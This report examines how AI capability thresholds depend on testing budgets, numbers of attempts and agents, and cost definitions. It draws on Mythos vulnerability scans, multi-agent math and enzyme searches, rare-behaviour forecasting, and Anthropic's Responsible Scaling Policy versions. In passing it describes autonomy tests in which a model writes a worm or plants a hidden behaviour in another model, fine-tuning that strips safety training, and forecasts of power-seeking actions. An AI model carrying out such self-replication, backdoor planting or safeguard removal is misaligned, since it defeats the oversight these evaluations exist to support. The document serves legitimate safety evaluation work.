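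The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, were stricter still. In November, Anthropic's free scanning service sent them 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), curl's lead developer, reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team accepted five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. The other four were not bugs, and following the advice in one of them would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Stenberg still considers the reports high in quality but thinks they classify bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. The team had also recently tightened its own criteria for what counts as a vulnerability.

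Suppose a report costs $400 to produce. The price of a success then varies about eightfold with the judge and the standard:

| Standard | Share of reports that meet it | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's reviewers: the flaw is real | 90.6% | $440 |
| Anthropic's reviewers: the flaw is high or critical | 62.4% | $640 |
| curl's maintainers: the bug is a vulnerability | 11.1% | $3,600 |

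The rows come from different samples. The first two cover findings the model rated serious, whereas Anthropic rated 44 of the 45 curl reports low. Curl is also an unusually hard target, because its maintainers had already used several AI scanners on it. But a tester who reports a cost per vulnerability without saying who judged the findings could be using any of these standards.

Anthropic accepts part of the criticism. It acknowledges on its dashboard that its true positives include flaws others had already reported and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. It calls the number of patches a more reliable but slower measure. Maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 reported flaws by 2 November.

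Other organisations have used the model to find many serious flaws. A ProPublica investigation republished on Techdirt's *bug hunting* page describes an internal Microsoft presentation, which reported that Mythos found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint in April. This supports Anthropic's claims about yield, but the story doesn't report what finding the bugs cost.

### Cheaper models

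In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI considers it unclear how much better Mythos Preview is than earlier models at finding flaws on a fixed budget. The number of serious flaws that 21 large organisations disclosed rose steeply after April, but so did spending on the search, with up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that money.

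Some of the evidence that cheaper models can find the same flaws as Mythos is weaker than it looks. The startup AISLE claims that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. *Will It Mythos?* (2026), a test published on the programming blog *I've done some things*, uses nine real flaws that Mythos found, and several other models could identify each of them when pointed directly at it. But pointing a model at a flaw tells it where to look, which nobody knew before the OpenBSD search. These results therefore reproduce only the $50 run and don't show that the other models could carry out the $20,000 search.

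The figures from an earlier experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5 do cover the whole search. In a simulation, Anthropic had the model examine 2,849 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. It found two previously unknown flaws for $3,476, or $1,738 each. Counting only the two successful scans, at the average price per scan, would give $1.22 each, about 1,400 times less. Exploiting the flaws would have earned $3,694, slightly more than the search cost. With only two successes, that margin could easily be luck. If it held up, though, a budget limit would be a poor guide to what a thief could do, because the proceeds could pay for the next search.

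The closest thing to a controlled comparison for Mythos Preview fixes the number of runs instead of the spending. Carlini and colleagues gave several models one run at each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source code. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes of the two mildest grades, and Mythos Preview caused 595. If a Mythos run costs more than about 2.3 times as much as an Opus run, Opus finds more of these mild crashes per dollar. That is quite possible, since *Anthropic's Mythos finds far more vulnerabilities but drives sharply higher scanning costs* (Chang, 2026) reports that Mythos greatly increased companies' token bills. At the most severe grade, where an attacker takes full control of the program, Mythos Preview succeeded ten times and Opus 4.6 never did, so in this test Mythos Preview achieved more of these per dollar whatever the price of a run.

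Newer models find more flaws in the same number of runs. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test on 21 known logic flaws with three runs per flaw. Working from the source code alone, Claude Opus 4.5 found 5, Mythos 5 found 11 and Mythos 5.2 found 15. When the researchers also told Mythos 5 which rule the code was supposed to follow, its score rose from 11 to 20, a larger gain than switching to Mythos 5.2 gave. The results don't include prices, so they don't show whether the cost per flaw is falling.

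### Testing a threshold sentence

Suppose a safety policy sets its threshold at a model that "can find serious unknown flaws without human help". If "can" means an even chance on a project like OpenBSD, and only a flaw as bad as the main one counts as serious, Mythos Preview crosses the threshold at a budget of about $14,000. If any of the several dozen other findings would count, it crosses between $240 and $380. A tester with $10,000 could therefore judge the model to be above or below the threshold, depending on the meaning of "serious". If "can" means only that the model has done it once, the $50 run is enough.

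"Without human help" is ambiguous too. Nobody guided the model during a run, but Anthropic's researchers built the scaffold and its contractors checked the results. A policy about attackers might reasonably leave out the contractors' work, since an attacker wouldn't need it.

Stating a budget would not fix this threshold, because an earlier model had arguably already crossed it. In February, Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported that Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown high-severity flaws with little or no prompting. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 to the public but withheld Mythos Preview, so a threshold that both models cross does not capture the difference that mattered to the company.

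That difference was mainly in turning flaws into working attacks. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports a test on the Firefox browser in which Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 of 250 trials and Opus 4.6 in two. Every trial started from a crash someone had already found, with some of the browser's defences removed, and nobody outside Anthropic had repeated the test. Still, unlike a threshold for finding flaws, a threshold for building attacks would separate the two models over a wide range of budgets.

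Mythos Preview could still fall below a stricter threshold that required a working remote attack. In several thousand scans of the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, it found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but it couldn't turn any of them into a working remote attack. At $20 a scan, those scans would have cost at least $60,000. It did build attacks for someone who already had an account on the machine, so whether it meets a threshold here depends on the attacker's initial access as well as the budget.

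## Results produced by hundreds or thousands of agents

The thousand runs on OpenBSD were separate attempts at the same task. Instances can also work together, dividing up a problem and building on each other's findings. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a scientific result that took hundreds or thousands of instances, which both companies call agents, and less than four days of computing. Anyone who cites these results as evidence of what "the model can do" has to decide whether "the model" means one instance or all of them together.

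### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether speeds in a smooth three-dimensional flow can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's agents proved that they can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

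The official prize problem has four versions. Proving A or B would show that flows stay smooth, and proving C or D would show that they can break down. OpenAI gave the versions to separate groups of agents, so it didn't have to guess the answer. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages within their group. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once.

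People steered the work at several points. OpenAI had started its agents on all the open Millennium Prize problems and some easier ones. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents settled a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents over from the other problems and gave them the Euler solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on, including to the group that succeeded. Partway through, they switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model, so more than one set of weights contributed to the proof.

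The agents finished about 88 hours after the first one started. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

A dispute over credit bears on how much the agents did unaided. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, had been working on these problems for almost a year, and OpenAI began its effort after hearing a rumour that turned out to be about them. According to Scientific American, the OpenAI mathematician Sébastien Bubeck said that the Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to theirs but denied that their work had influenced it. In a statement quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), Buckmaster says he asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on drafts the pair had put into Codex and got no answer.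 OpenAI says it accessed no specific user data for the project but can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

The Euler result is better evidence than the Navier–Stokes result of what the agents can do by themselves. Bubeck said the agents reached it by a completely different route from the two mathematicians, and it came before staff began pooling ideas for Navier–Stokes. It also took about a hundredth as many agents.

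### The enzyme search

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes a search in which the company's scientists gave "only high-level direction". They asked for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and pointed the agents to a database of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins. Constantin's *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (2026) reports that one agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they went. The agents recovered about 200,000 clusters of these enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to read.

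A single agent made the discovery while following a side path. While reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme from a virus that infects bacteria, it noticed a row of evenly spaced repeats. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Before reporting the find, the agent counted the repeats, checked whether they matched any known system and searched published papers for earlier descriptions. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* why earlier surveys could have missed such a pattern. Standard software sorts sequences by features chosen in advance, and the experts who might notice something else can't read that much data.

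No program could check this result the way Lean checked the proof. Anthropic's scientists showed in the laboratory that the repeats produce a set of short RNAs, but they have not yet shown that the enzyme is active, and nobody knows what the system does. The search took less than a day, but more agents would not do much to speed up the experiments still needed to find out.

### What agent-hours leave out

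Multiplying the number of agents by the duration gives a rough size for each run, in agent-hours.

| | Navier–Stokes proof | Enzyme search |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | about 10,000 at once | 949 sessions |
| Duration | 88 hours | 21.5 hours |
| Agent-hours, at most | 880,000 | 20,400 |
| Tokens | 130 billion (output only) | 215.6 million |
| Tokens per agent-hour, if all agents ran throughout | 148,000 | 10,600 |

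The mathematics run was about 43 times larger than the enzyme search in agent-hours but 600 times larger in tokens. One reason may be that the two agent-hour totals overstate the work by different amounts. OpenAI moved agents to Navier–Stokes partway through, so 10,000 of them can't all have worked on it for 88 hours. For the enzyme search, *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* (张, 2026) describes about 950 agents working in parallel for 21 hours, but Constantin counts 949 sessions, which may have run one after another. If those agents produced tokens at the rate in the Navier–Stokes column, each session lasted about an hour and a half, and only about 70 ran at any one time. More could have run at once, since agents also wait for database searches to finish.

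Agent-hours also omit any computing that the agents direct. In one setup in Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, a single session designed proteins for several targets over 48 hours, with up to 12,500 H100 chip-hours for specialised design software and other tools. The session amounts to 48 agent-hours, but using the whole allowance would have required about 260 chips running throughout. A threshold that limited only the number of agents would count this session the same as one without access to those chips.

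The unit also doesn't show how much a run costs. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost of the Navier–Stokes proof in the "millions of dollars". Willison calculates that the 300 billion output tokens OpenAI used on all its attempted problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At that rate, the 130 billion for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million, although OpenAI's own costs for an unreleased model could be quite different. The enzyme search would cost about $11,000 at the same rate, plus the laboratory work. A wealthy hobbyist could afford that, so small groups may be able to afford a run with hundreds of agents.

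### When more copies help

Copies help most when they can work on separate parts of a problem and someone can easily recognise a good result. The enzyme search fits the first condition well, because an agent can examine one stretch of DNA without using what others have found elsewhere. For this kind of work, extra copies mainly save time. A single agent could in principle have done all the sessions in turn, which would have taken about two months at the pace assumed above.

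By the same arithmetic, a lone agent would have needed up to a century for Navier–Stokes, but this estimate is much less meaningful. A lone agent might have used far fewer tokens, because it wouldn't have pursued thousands of approaches at once, or it might never have found the right one. OpenAI doesn't report how smaller groups did on the problem, so we can't tell from its account whether 10,000 agents were necessary.

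Whether a team of agents outperforms a single agent seems to depend on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 180 configurations, using the same tools and matched token budgets. On financial analysis, which agents can divide into separate questions, a team with a coordinator scored 80.9% higher than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Teams also helped little, or lowered performance, once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks.

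Part of the loss came from coordination. Agents that share a fixed budget spend some of it explaining things to each other, which leaves less for the task. They can also pass on mistakes. In the same experiments, errors grew 17-fold when agents worked without checking each other, but about fourfold when a coordinator reviewed their work. OpenAI's agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes. Ten thousand agents form about 50 million pairs, so unless many messages went to several agents at once, most pairs never communicated directly.

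These experiments used small teams, and OpenAI was not dividing a fixed budget. In *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Qian, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested some networks of more than a thousand agents. Performance followed an S-shaped curve, rising quickly at first and then levelling off. The models were much weaker than those of late 2026, so performance would probably level off at a different number of agents now.

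Teams of agents seem to do better than single agents partly because they use more tokens. In *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), Anthropic reports that a team of Claude models beat a single one by 90.2% on an internal research test. It also reports that the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance on a web-browsing benchmark. To measure what the extra agents contribute, a tester has to give a single agent the team's total budget, as Kim and colleagues did.

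Steps that have to happen in sequence put a limit on speed. If a share s of the work is sequential and n copies divide the rest perfectly, the team is faster than one copy by a factor of

n / (1 + (n − 1)s)

Under Amdahl's law, the steps that must be done in sequence limit how much extra copies can speed up a task. If those steps make up a share s of 5% of the work, a hundred copies are about 17 times as fast as one, and 10,000 copies are only about 20 times as fast. *UpSkill* uses the same formula as a rough correction for correlated attempts, with the correlation ρ in place of s, so shared blind spots limit a large team in much the same way as sequential steps do.

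OpenAI encouraged its groups to try different approaches, which should lower the correlation between them, and pooled their ideas only later. But after pooling, a mistaken idea that looks promising will spread to every group. Lean protects against accepting a false proof, but thousands of agents could still spend days on the same dead end.

### Judging the model or the team

If a threshold read "can solve a major open problem in mathematics", OpenAI's model would cross it with 10,000 copies. The Euler result suggests that 100 copies may be enough, depending on what counts as major. It is unknown whether one copy would be enough.

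There is a good case for judging a model by what a single copy can do. Developers protect the weights and train the model to refuse, and both measures apply however many copies someone runs. The number of copies depends on the user's money and hardware. If testers could assume any number of copies, a weak model might cross almost any threshold that repeated attempts can meet, and the test would no longer distinguish weak models from strong ones. Testing every new model with 10,000 agents would also cost millions of dollars per task.

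The harm from a model depends on how many copies people actually run. A thief with stolen weights and a few servers might run a handful, but the developer can run thousands. A single-copy test is therefore a particularly poor guide to whether a company could automate its own research, since the company would never run just one. It is a better guide to what a novice could do with a chatbot, though even a novice can open several sessions.

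A practical compromise would be to test one, ten and a hundred agents and see whether the score is still rising, much as AISI did with token budgets. This would have detected the Euler result, which took at most about 5,000 agent-hours, but it might have missed the Navier–Stokes proof. Extrapolating from a hundred agents to 10,000 is risky when a task gives no partial credit, because the score can stay at zero until the team is large enough.

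### Rare behaviour among billions of queries

The number of copies also matters when they serve separate users and never work together. Goemans and colleagues warn that widespread use can produce effects that nobody can predict from the model alone, for example when one model becomes so common that a subtle flaw in it turns up everywhere. A behaviour too rare to show up in testing can occur often when many copies are in use.

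Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions in response to one query in 10 million. A developer that tests 3,000 queries has a 0.03% chance of seeing this happen, but it would happen about 100 times over a billion real queries. More generally, a test of 3,000 queries with no failures only shows, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.1%, which still allows for up to about a million failures in a billion queries.

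In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to estimate such risks. They estimate each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that it will produce the bad behaviour, rather than recording only whether it did. They can do this by sampling many responses to the query. For one specific harmful text, they can calculate the probability directly from the probabilities the model gives to each successive token, even if the text would almost never appear in a sample.

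The researchers then look at the riskiest queries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood, suggests how the highest probability should grow as the number of queries rises. If p is the highest elicitation probability among n queries, then approximately

−log p = C × n^(−b)

where C and b are constants that the researchers fit to the test data. In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a chance of about 1 in 32,000. In powers of ten, −log p has fallen from 6 to 4.5, or by a quarter. If it falls by a quarter with every further tenfold increase, the riskiest of a million queries has a chance of about 1 in 80. A tester who had sampled each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen nothing.

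Jones and colleagues tested the method on behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and taking power-seeking actions. It could forecast risks for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. In 86% of cases, the forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the true value, so a forecast of 1% could mean a true value anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. That is accurate enough to warn a developer that a problem is likely to appear after release, but not to determine whether a risk is just above or just below a threshold.

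The method also assumes that real queries resemble the test queries. People trying to get past a model's safeguards will look for queries the testers didn't think of, and they share the ones that work. The forecast is therefore more reliable for accidental failures than for deliberate misuse.

Capability thresholds concern whether a model can do something, so these forecasts of how often it will do it are most useful for deciding whether safeguards are adequate once a model has crossed a threshold. That depends on the expected number of queries, because a model that is safe enough for a trial with a thousand users may not be safe enough for a billion.

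If an agent does something harmful in one message out of a million, a test of a few thousand messages will probably miss it. But a large team of agents can send millions of messages in a single project. OpenAI's agents sent 2.7 million while working on Navier–Stokes, and at a rate of one in a million, the chance of at least one harmful message among them would be about 93%.

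## Anthropic's thresholds from 2023 to 2026

In September 2023, Anthropic put numbers on several operating conditions that most thresholds leave out: a price per attempt, a number of attempts, a success rate and a limit on the cost of elicitation. It had dropped all four by October 2024. By July 2026, one of its thresholds again had a cost limit, but of a very different kind. Anthropic has published nine versions of its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and has explained most of the changes. Its reasons are useful to anyone deciding whether to include such conditions in a threshold.

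### Version 1.0 and the 1% rule

Version 1.0 sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models of the time, such as Claude 2, and ASL-3 required much stronger protection. Anthropic (2023) placed a model in ASL-3 if it had either of two dangerous abilities "immediately, or with additional post-training techniques corresponding to less than 1%" of its total training cost. One was substantially raising the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, for instance with a biological weapon. The other was an early form of self-replication, in which a model gathers resources and keeps copies of itself running without human help.

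Anthropic used "post-training techniques" to mean the best elicitation methods it knew of, including scaffolds, tools, prompts and fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples). The rule therefore covered what a model could do after some affordable improvement, as well as what it could already do when tested. A model that refused to discuss pathogens could still belong in ASL-3, because Anthropic expected that fine-tuning could almost certainly remove its safety training for less than 1% of the training cost. This made sense as a precaution against theft, because a thief would pay only for the improvements and not for the original training.

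However, the limit rose with a model's training cost, even though attackers don't get richer when developers spend more on training. At 1%, it was $500,000 for a model that cost $50 million to train and $10 million for one that cost $1 billion. The rule also covered the cost of improving a model but set no budget for running it afterwards, which is what the $20,000 in the OpenBSD search was spent on.

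### The autonomy tests

An appendix set a running budget only for self-replication. It listed five sample tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. One required the model to write a worm that spreads to poorly secured machines, and another required it to train a hidden behaviour into an open model.

| Condition | Rule in version 1.0 |
|---|---|
| Inference budget | About $1,000 per attempt |
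| Attempts | 10 per task |
| Passing a task | At least one success |
| Reaching the threshold | Passes on at least half the tasks |
| Elicitation | Best known methods, including training on similar tasks |
| Human help during an attempt | None |

Anthropic chose $1,000 because it was roughly the cost of eight hours of an expert's time. Testers could stop early if the model was clearly making no progress, and they were supposed to raise the budget to account for known efficiency improvements they hadn't built in. A person would read the transcripts to find out whether the model or the scaffold had caused a failure. At these limits, inference for all five tasks would cost at most $50,000.

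Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts, because it thought developers could easily improve a model that succeeds 10% of the time. If a model has a 10% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, it passes a given task with probability 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. If it has the same chance on all five tasks, it passes at least three of them, and so reaches the threshold, about 77% of the time. With one attempt per task, it would reach the threshold less than 1% of the time.

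Someone who read only the main text could have missed this. The main text set the threshold at a "50% aggregate success rate" on the tasks, which sounds as though half of all attempts must succeed.

The appendix set no time limit and no number of instances, although Anthropic warned in its notes on ASL-4, the next level up, that the abilities of many models working together might be hard to predict. Anthropic gave no comparable numbers for biological weapons because it was still working out the tests with outside experts.

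Version 1.0 also set a testing schedule. Anthropic measured progress in effective compute, which is roughly the computing needed to train an equally good model without any improvement in methods. It planned to test whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, and at least every three months to catch gains from better fine-tuning and tools. It aimed for its tests to trigger a warning at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous, so that a model that just missed the warning at one test would still be short of the danger at the next.

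### What replaced the numbers in 2024

When Anthropic released version 2.0 in October 2024, it also listed where it had fallen short of version 1.0. According to Anthropic's policy log (2026), some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, including best-of-N (generating several answers and keeping the best) and chain-of-thought prompting (asking the model to reason step by step before it answers). The company had disclosed the gap in an internal report and considered the risk of a substantial underestimate low. It also admitted that its tests in one field had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, because its methods couldn't predict one with confidence.

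A test without best-of-N can miss much of a model's ability, as in the invented break-in. Outsiders could recognise the omission as a shortfall only because Anthropic had promised in version 1.0 to test with close to the best known methods.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) removed both the 1% rule and the sixfold buffer. Testers now had to show that they couldn't get sufficiently useful results "when given enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers". They would use versions of the model without safety training and consider the scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting that such attackers could obtain. This fixed a flaw in the old rule, which had tied an attacker's assumed resources to the developer's training costs. But the policy didn't specify an amount, so testers still had to decide how much money a realistic attacker has.

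The weapons threshold kept a little more detail. Its appendix assumed attackers who started with no specialised expertise and had up to a year to work. It also assumed they had funding, but again did not state how much. It compared what they could do with the model to a baseline of what they could do with the online resources of 2023.

Anthropic would also treat a model as having crossed a threshold if the company could not show that the model was far enough below it. This rule partly makes up for vague conditions, because an unclear result leads to more protection, but it works only if the company is willing to judge its own evidence inadequate.

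Anthropic changed its schedule to require full testing after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated elicitation improvements, whichever came first. Effective compute measures gains from training, so it would not rise if a user gave the same weights ten times as much inference compute. Only the six-month rule covered improvements in how people use a finished model. Anthropic said it used calendar time because it could not measure those improvements.

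Version 2.0 also introduced a threshold for AI research and development. A model could meet it by automating the work of an entry-level researcher or by causing a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which Anthropic defined as two years' progress in one. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, the product of 4.2 for more hardware, 2.8 for better algorithms and 3 for improvements after training. The acceleration would therefore require growth of 35², or roughly a thousandfold, in one year.

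Version 2.1, in March 2025, split this into two thresholds, and version 2.2 kept them. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a model reached AI R&D-4 if it could "fully automate" the job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works entirely remotely. AI R&D-5 was the threshold for dramatic acceleration. For a model at AI R&D-4, the policy required ASL-3 security and a written argument, called an affirmative case, that the company had reduced the risks from models pursuing their own goals to acceptable levels.

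The definition of AI R&D-4 sets no price limit. Read literally, it would include a model that did a junior researcher's job for $10 million a year, though Anthropic presumably didn't mean that. The definition also doesn't specify how many copies of the model may share the job or how much of their work a person may check.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the end of AI R&D-4

In February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4. It added that confidently ruling out the threshold was getting harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". The decision therefore depended at least partly on staff judgment.

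When Anthropic released the previous model, Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. It published the report for Opus 4.6 together with its verdict on the threshold. This is a reasonable way to handle a borderline case, because readers get much of the risk analysis even if the verdict is wrong.

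In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that the report didn't adequately support Anthropic's claim that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR was criticizing the evidence, so the claim could still be true.

Two weeks after the verdict on Opus 4.6, Anthropic dropped AI R&D-4. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, explain that version 3.0 merged the two research thresholds into one, based on the old AI R&D-5. The new policy also removed the commitment to write an affirmative case, although it recommends something similar for the whole industry. A model that could replace junior researchers but not senior ones would have crossed AI R&D-4 but would probably not cross the new threshold.

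### Version 3.4 and the factor of five

Anthropic revised the merged threshold in April 2026 and again in July. The July text, version 3.4, was still in force in November. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets two conditions, either of which meets the threshold. The replacement condition is met if the company's models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers "at competitive costs (i.e., within a factor of 5)". The acceleration condition is met if AI progress has doubled, or the company expects it to, for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automated research.

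The replacement condition includes a cost limit, presumably five times what the staff cost, and implies a rough scale. AI R&D-4 left both open. The scale is implied because replacing an entire research staff takes a large number of instances, however the developer arranges them. Because the condition refers to "our models", the company also can't avoid the threshold by dividing the work among several models that each fall short.

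The scale depends on how many people the company employs. If the company hires a thousand more researchers, its models have more work to cover. If it replaces half of its researchers with AI, the group left for comparison is smaller and probably more senior.

In an invented example, a developer employs 1,000 researchers and engineers at $600,000 each, or $600 million a year. Its model can do all their work if 20,000 instances run day and night, which comes to 175.2 million instance-hours a year. At $20 per instance-hour, the model costs $3.5 billion a year. That is 5.8 times the cost of the staff and above the fivefold limit of $3 billion, so the developer has not reached the threshold.

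If the price then falls by 20%, to $16 an hour, the bill drops to $2.8 billion, or 4.7 times the cost of the staff, and the developer reaches the threshold without changing the model's weights. A price cut of about 14% or a 17% pay rise for the researchers would also have been enough.

The verdict also depends on what counts as a cost, which version 3.4 does not define.

| What the developer counts | Staff | Models | Ratio | Condition met? |
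|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pay and the original $20 price | $0.6 billion | $3.5 billion | 5.8 | No |
| Full pay and the reduced $16 price | $0.6 billion | $2.8 billion | 4.7 | Yes |
| Full pay and the developer's own cost of $10 an hour | $0.6 billion | $1.75 billion | 2.9 | Yes |
| Salaries without shares ($300,000 each) and the $16 price | $0.3 billion | $2.8 billion | 9.3 | No |
| The first row plus $5 billion of computing for experiments on each side | $5.6 billion | $8.5 billion | 1.5 | Yes |

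The last row matters most. People and models doing AI research both need computing for their experiments, and if that cost is large, including it brings the two totals close together. A developer that includes it can cross the threshold with a model that costs nearly six times as much as the people it replaces.

The condition doesn't specify speed either. For the same money, the developer could in principle run 240,000 instances for a month instead of 20,000 for a year. If the work divided well, it would get a year's research in a month, which is far more dangerous, at the same cost ratio. A price also doesn't show that the chips exist. A developer with hardware for only 5,000 instances could cover about a quarter of the work. Anthropic's wording, that its models "would be able to" substitute, suggests that the missing chips may be hypothetical, but a reader could reasonably take it to mean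 that the chips must exist.

A model that costs six times as much as the researchers it replaces is still worrying, because a company that wants faster progress more than savings might pay for it. The factor of five is therefore best understood as a test of whether replacing researchers makes economic sense, and it could miss a developer or government that doesn't care about the price.

### The acceleration condition

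The acceleration condition avoids most of these counting problems because it concerns what has happened at the company. If progress has doubled, it did so with the compute, scaffolds and number of instances the company used, so nobody has to choose a budget for a test.

Doubling means fitting two years' progress into one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much training compute and three times better algorithms, a ninefold gain in all. A year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain. Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily double the pace of progress. The company compares the pace with both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Version 2.0 used a published figure of 35-fold a year, which outsiders could check, while the new baseline depends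 more on the company's own data.

In July, Anthropic also said that the threshold would not be crossed if other sources of progress dried up and AI tools exactly made up for the loss. Progress would then be twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but no faster than before, so the trend might continue at the same rate. The company wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

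Compute also makes it hard to explain why the pace of progress has doubled. Under version 3.4, the cause must plausibly be automated research and engineering, as opposed to factors such as a larger staff or more compute. But a company that uses AI agents as researchers can run more of them by adding compute. If it doubles the chips that run these agents and progress speeds up, automated research and added compute are both causes.

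### Anthropic's verdicts on later models

The first hard case for the acceleration condition came within months. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces Anthropic's statements through its August risk report and the filings for its stock market listing. In August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, which had seen the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures.

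A gap of 0.03 is far too small to support a verdict. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's later estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models hadn't. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read the same public evidence in November and concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold.

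On 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had published its assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. It did not think the model had met the threshold, though it called this uncertain. Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing the whole research staff at a competitive cost.

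The two statements are compatible, because one is about a model and the other is about the company. They also show how much the threshold has changed since 2023. A tester with $50,000 could have run the 2023 autonomy tests on any model and got an answer, but nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the November determination, which depends partly on private forecasts. METR saw much of the private data, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could speed up other developers.

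Relying on forecasts can help a company start its precautions in time. Measured progress lags behind the research that produces it, so a company that waited for a clear doubling in the data would act late. Anthropic acknowledged in a filing that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it occurred.

### Weapons thresholds and the footnote on resources

For weapons, Anthropic describes the people who might use the model and their resources. The threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons concerns a "well-resourced team" that could use the model in place of one of the world's few leading specialists. A footnote in version 3.4 gives the example of a programme with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from top universities. According to another footnote, "few" means something like hundreds. Anthropic compares what the team could do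 with the model to what it could do with the best AI models of 2023.

This gives a tester more information than "realistic attackers" did. A team with millions of dollars can afford many attempts, so a test that stops after $500 is clearly too small. However, the footnote doesn't divide the money between computing and laboratory work, and it sets no deadline. A team that spends everything on equipment has a much smaller token budget than one that rents its laboratory and buys compute.

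The threshold for known weapons is less specific. It refers to individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, but specifies no sum of money and omits version 2.0's one-year limit. For a lone attacker, those numbers would determine how many attempts a tester should make.

The factor-of-five cost ratio compares the model with human labour, so it changes with salaries. The footnote's description of resources compares the model's price with the attackers' budget, so it doesn't depend on salaries, but a fixed budget buys more attempts whenever inference gets cheaper. Each suits its purpose, because a company automating its research needs to know whether AI is competitive with staff, while people running a weapons programme need to know whether they can pay for it at all.

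### Why Anthropic became less specific

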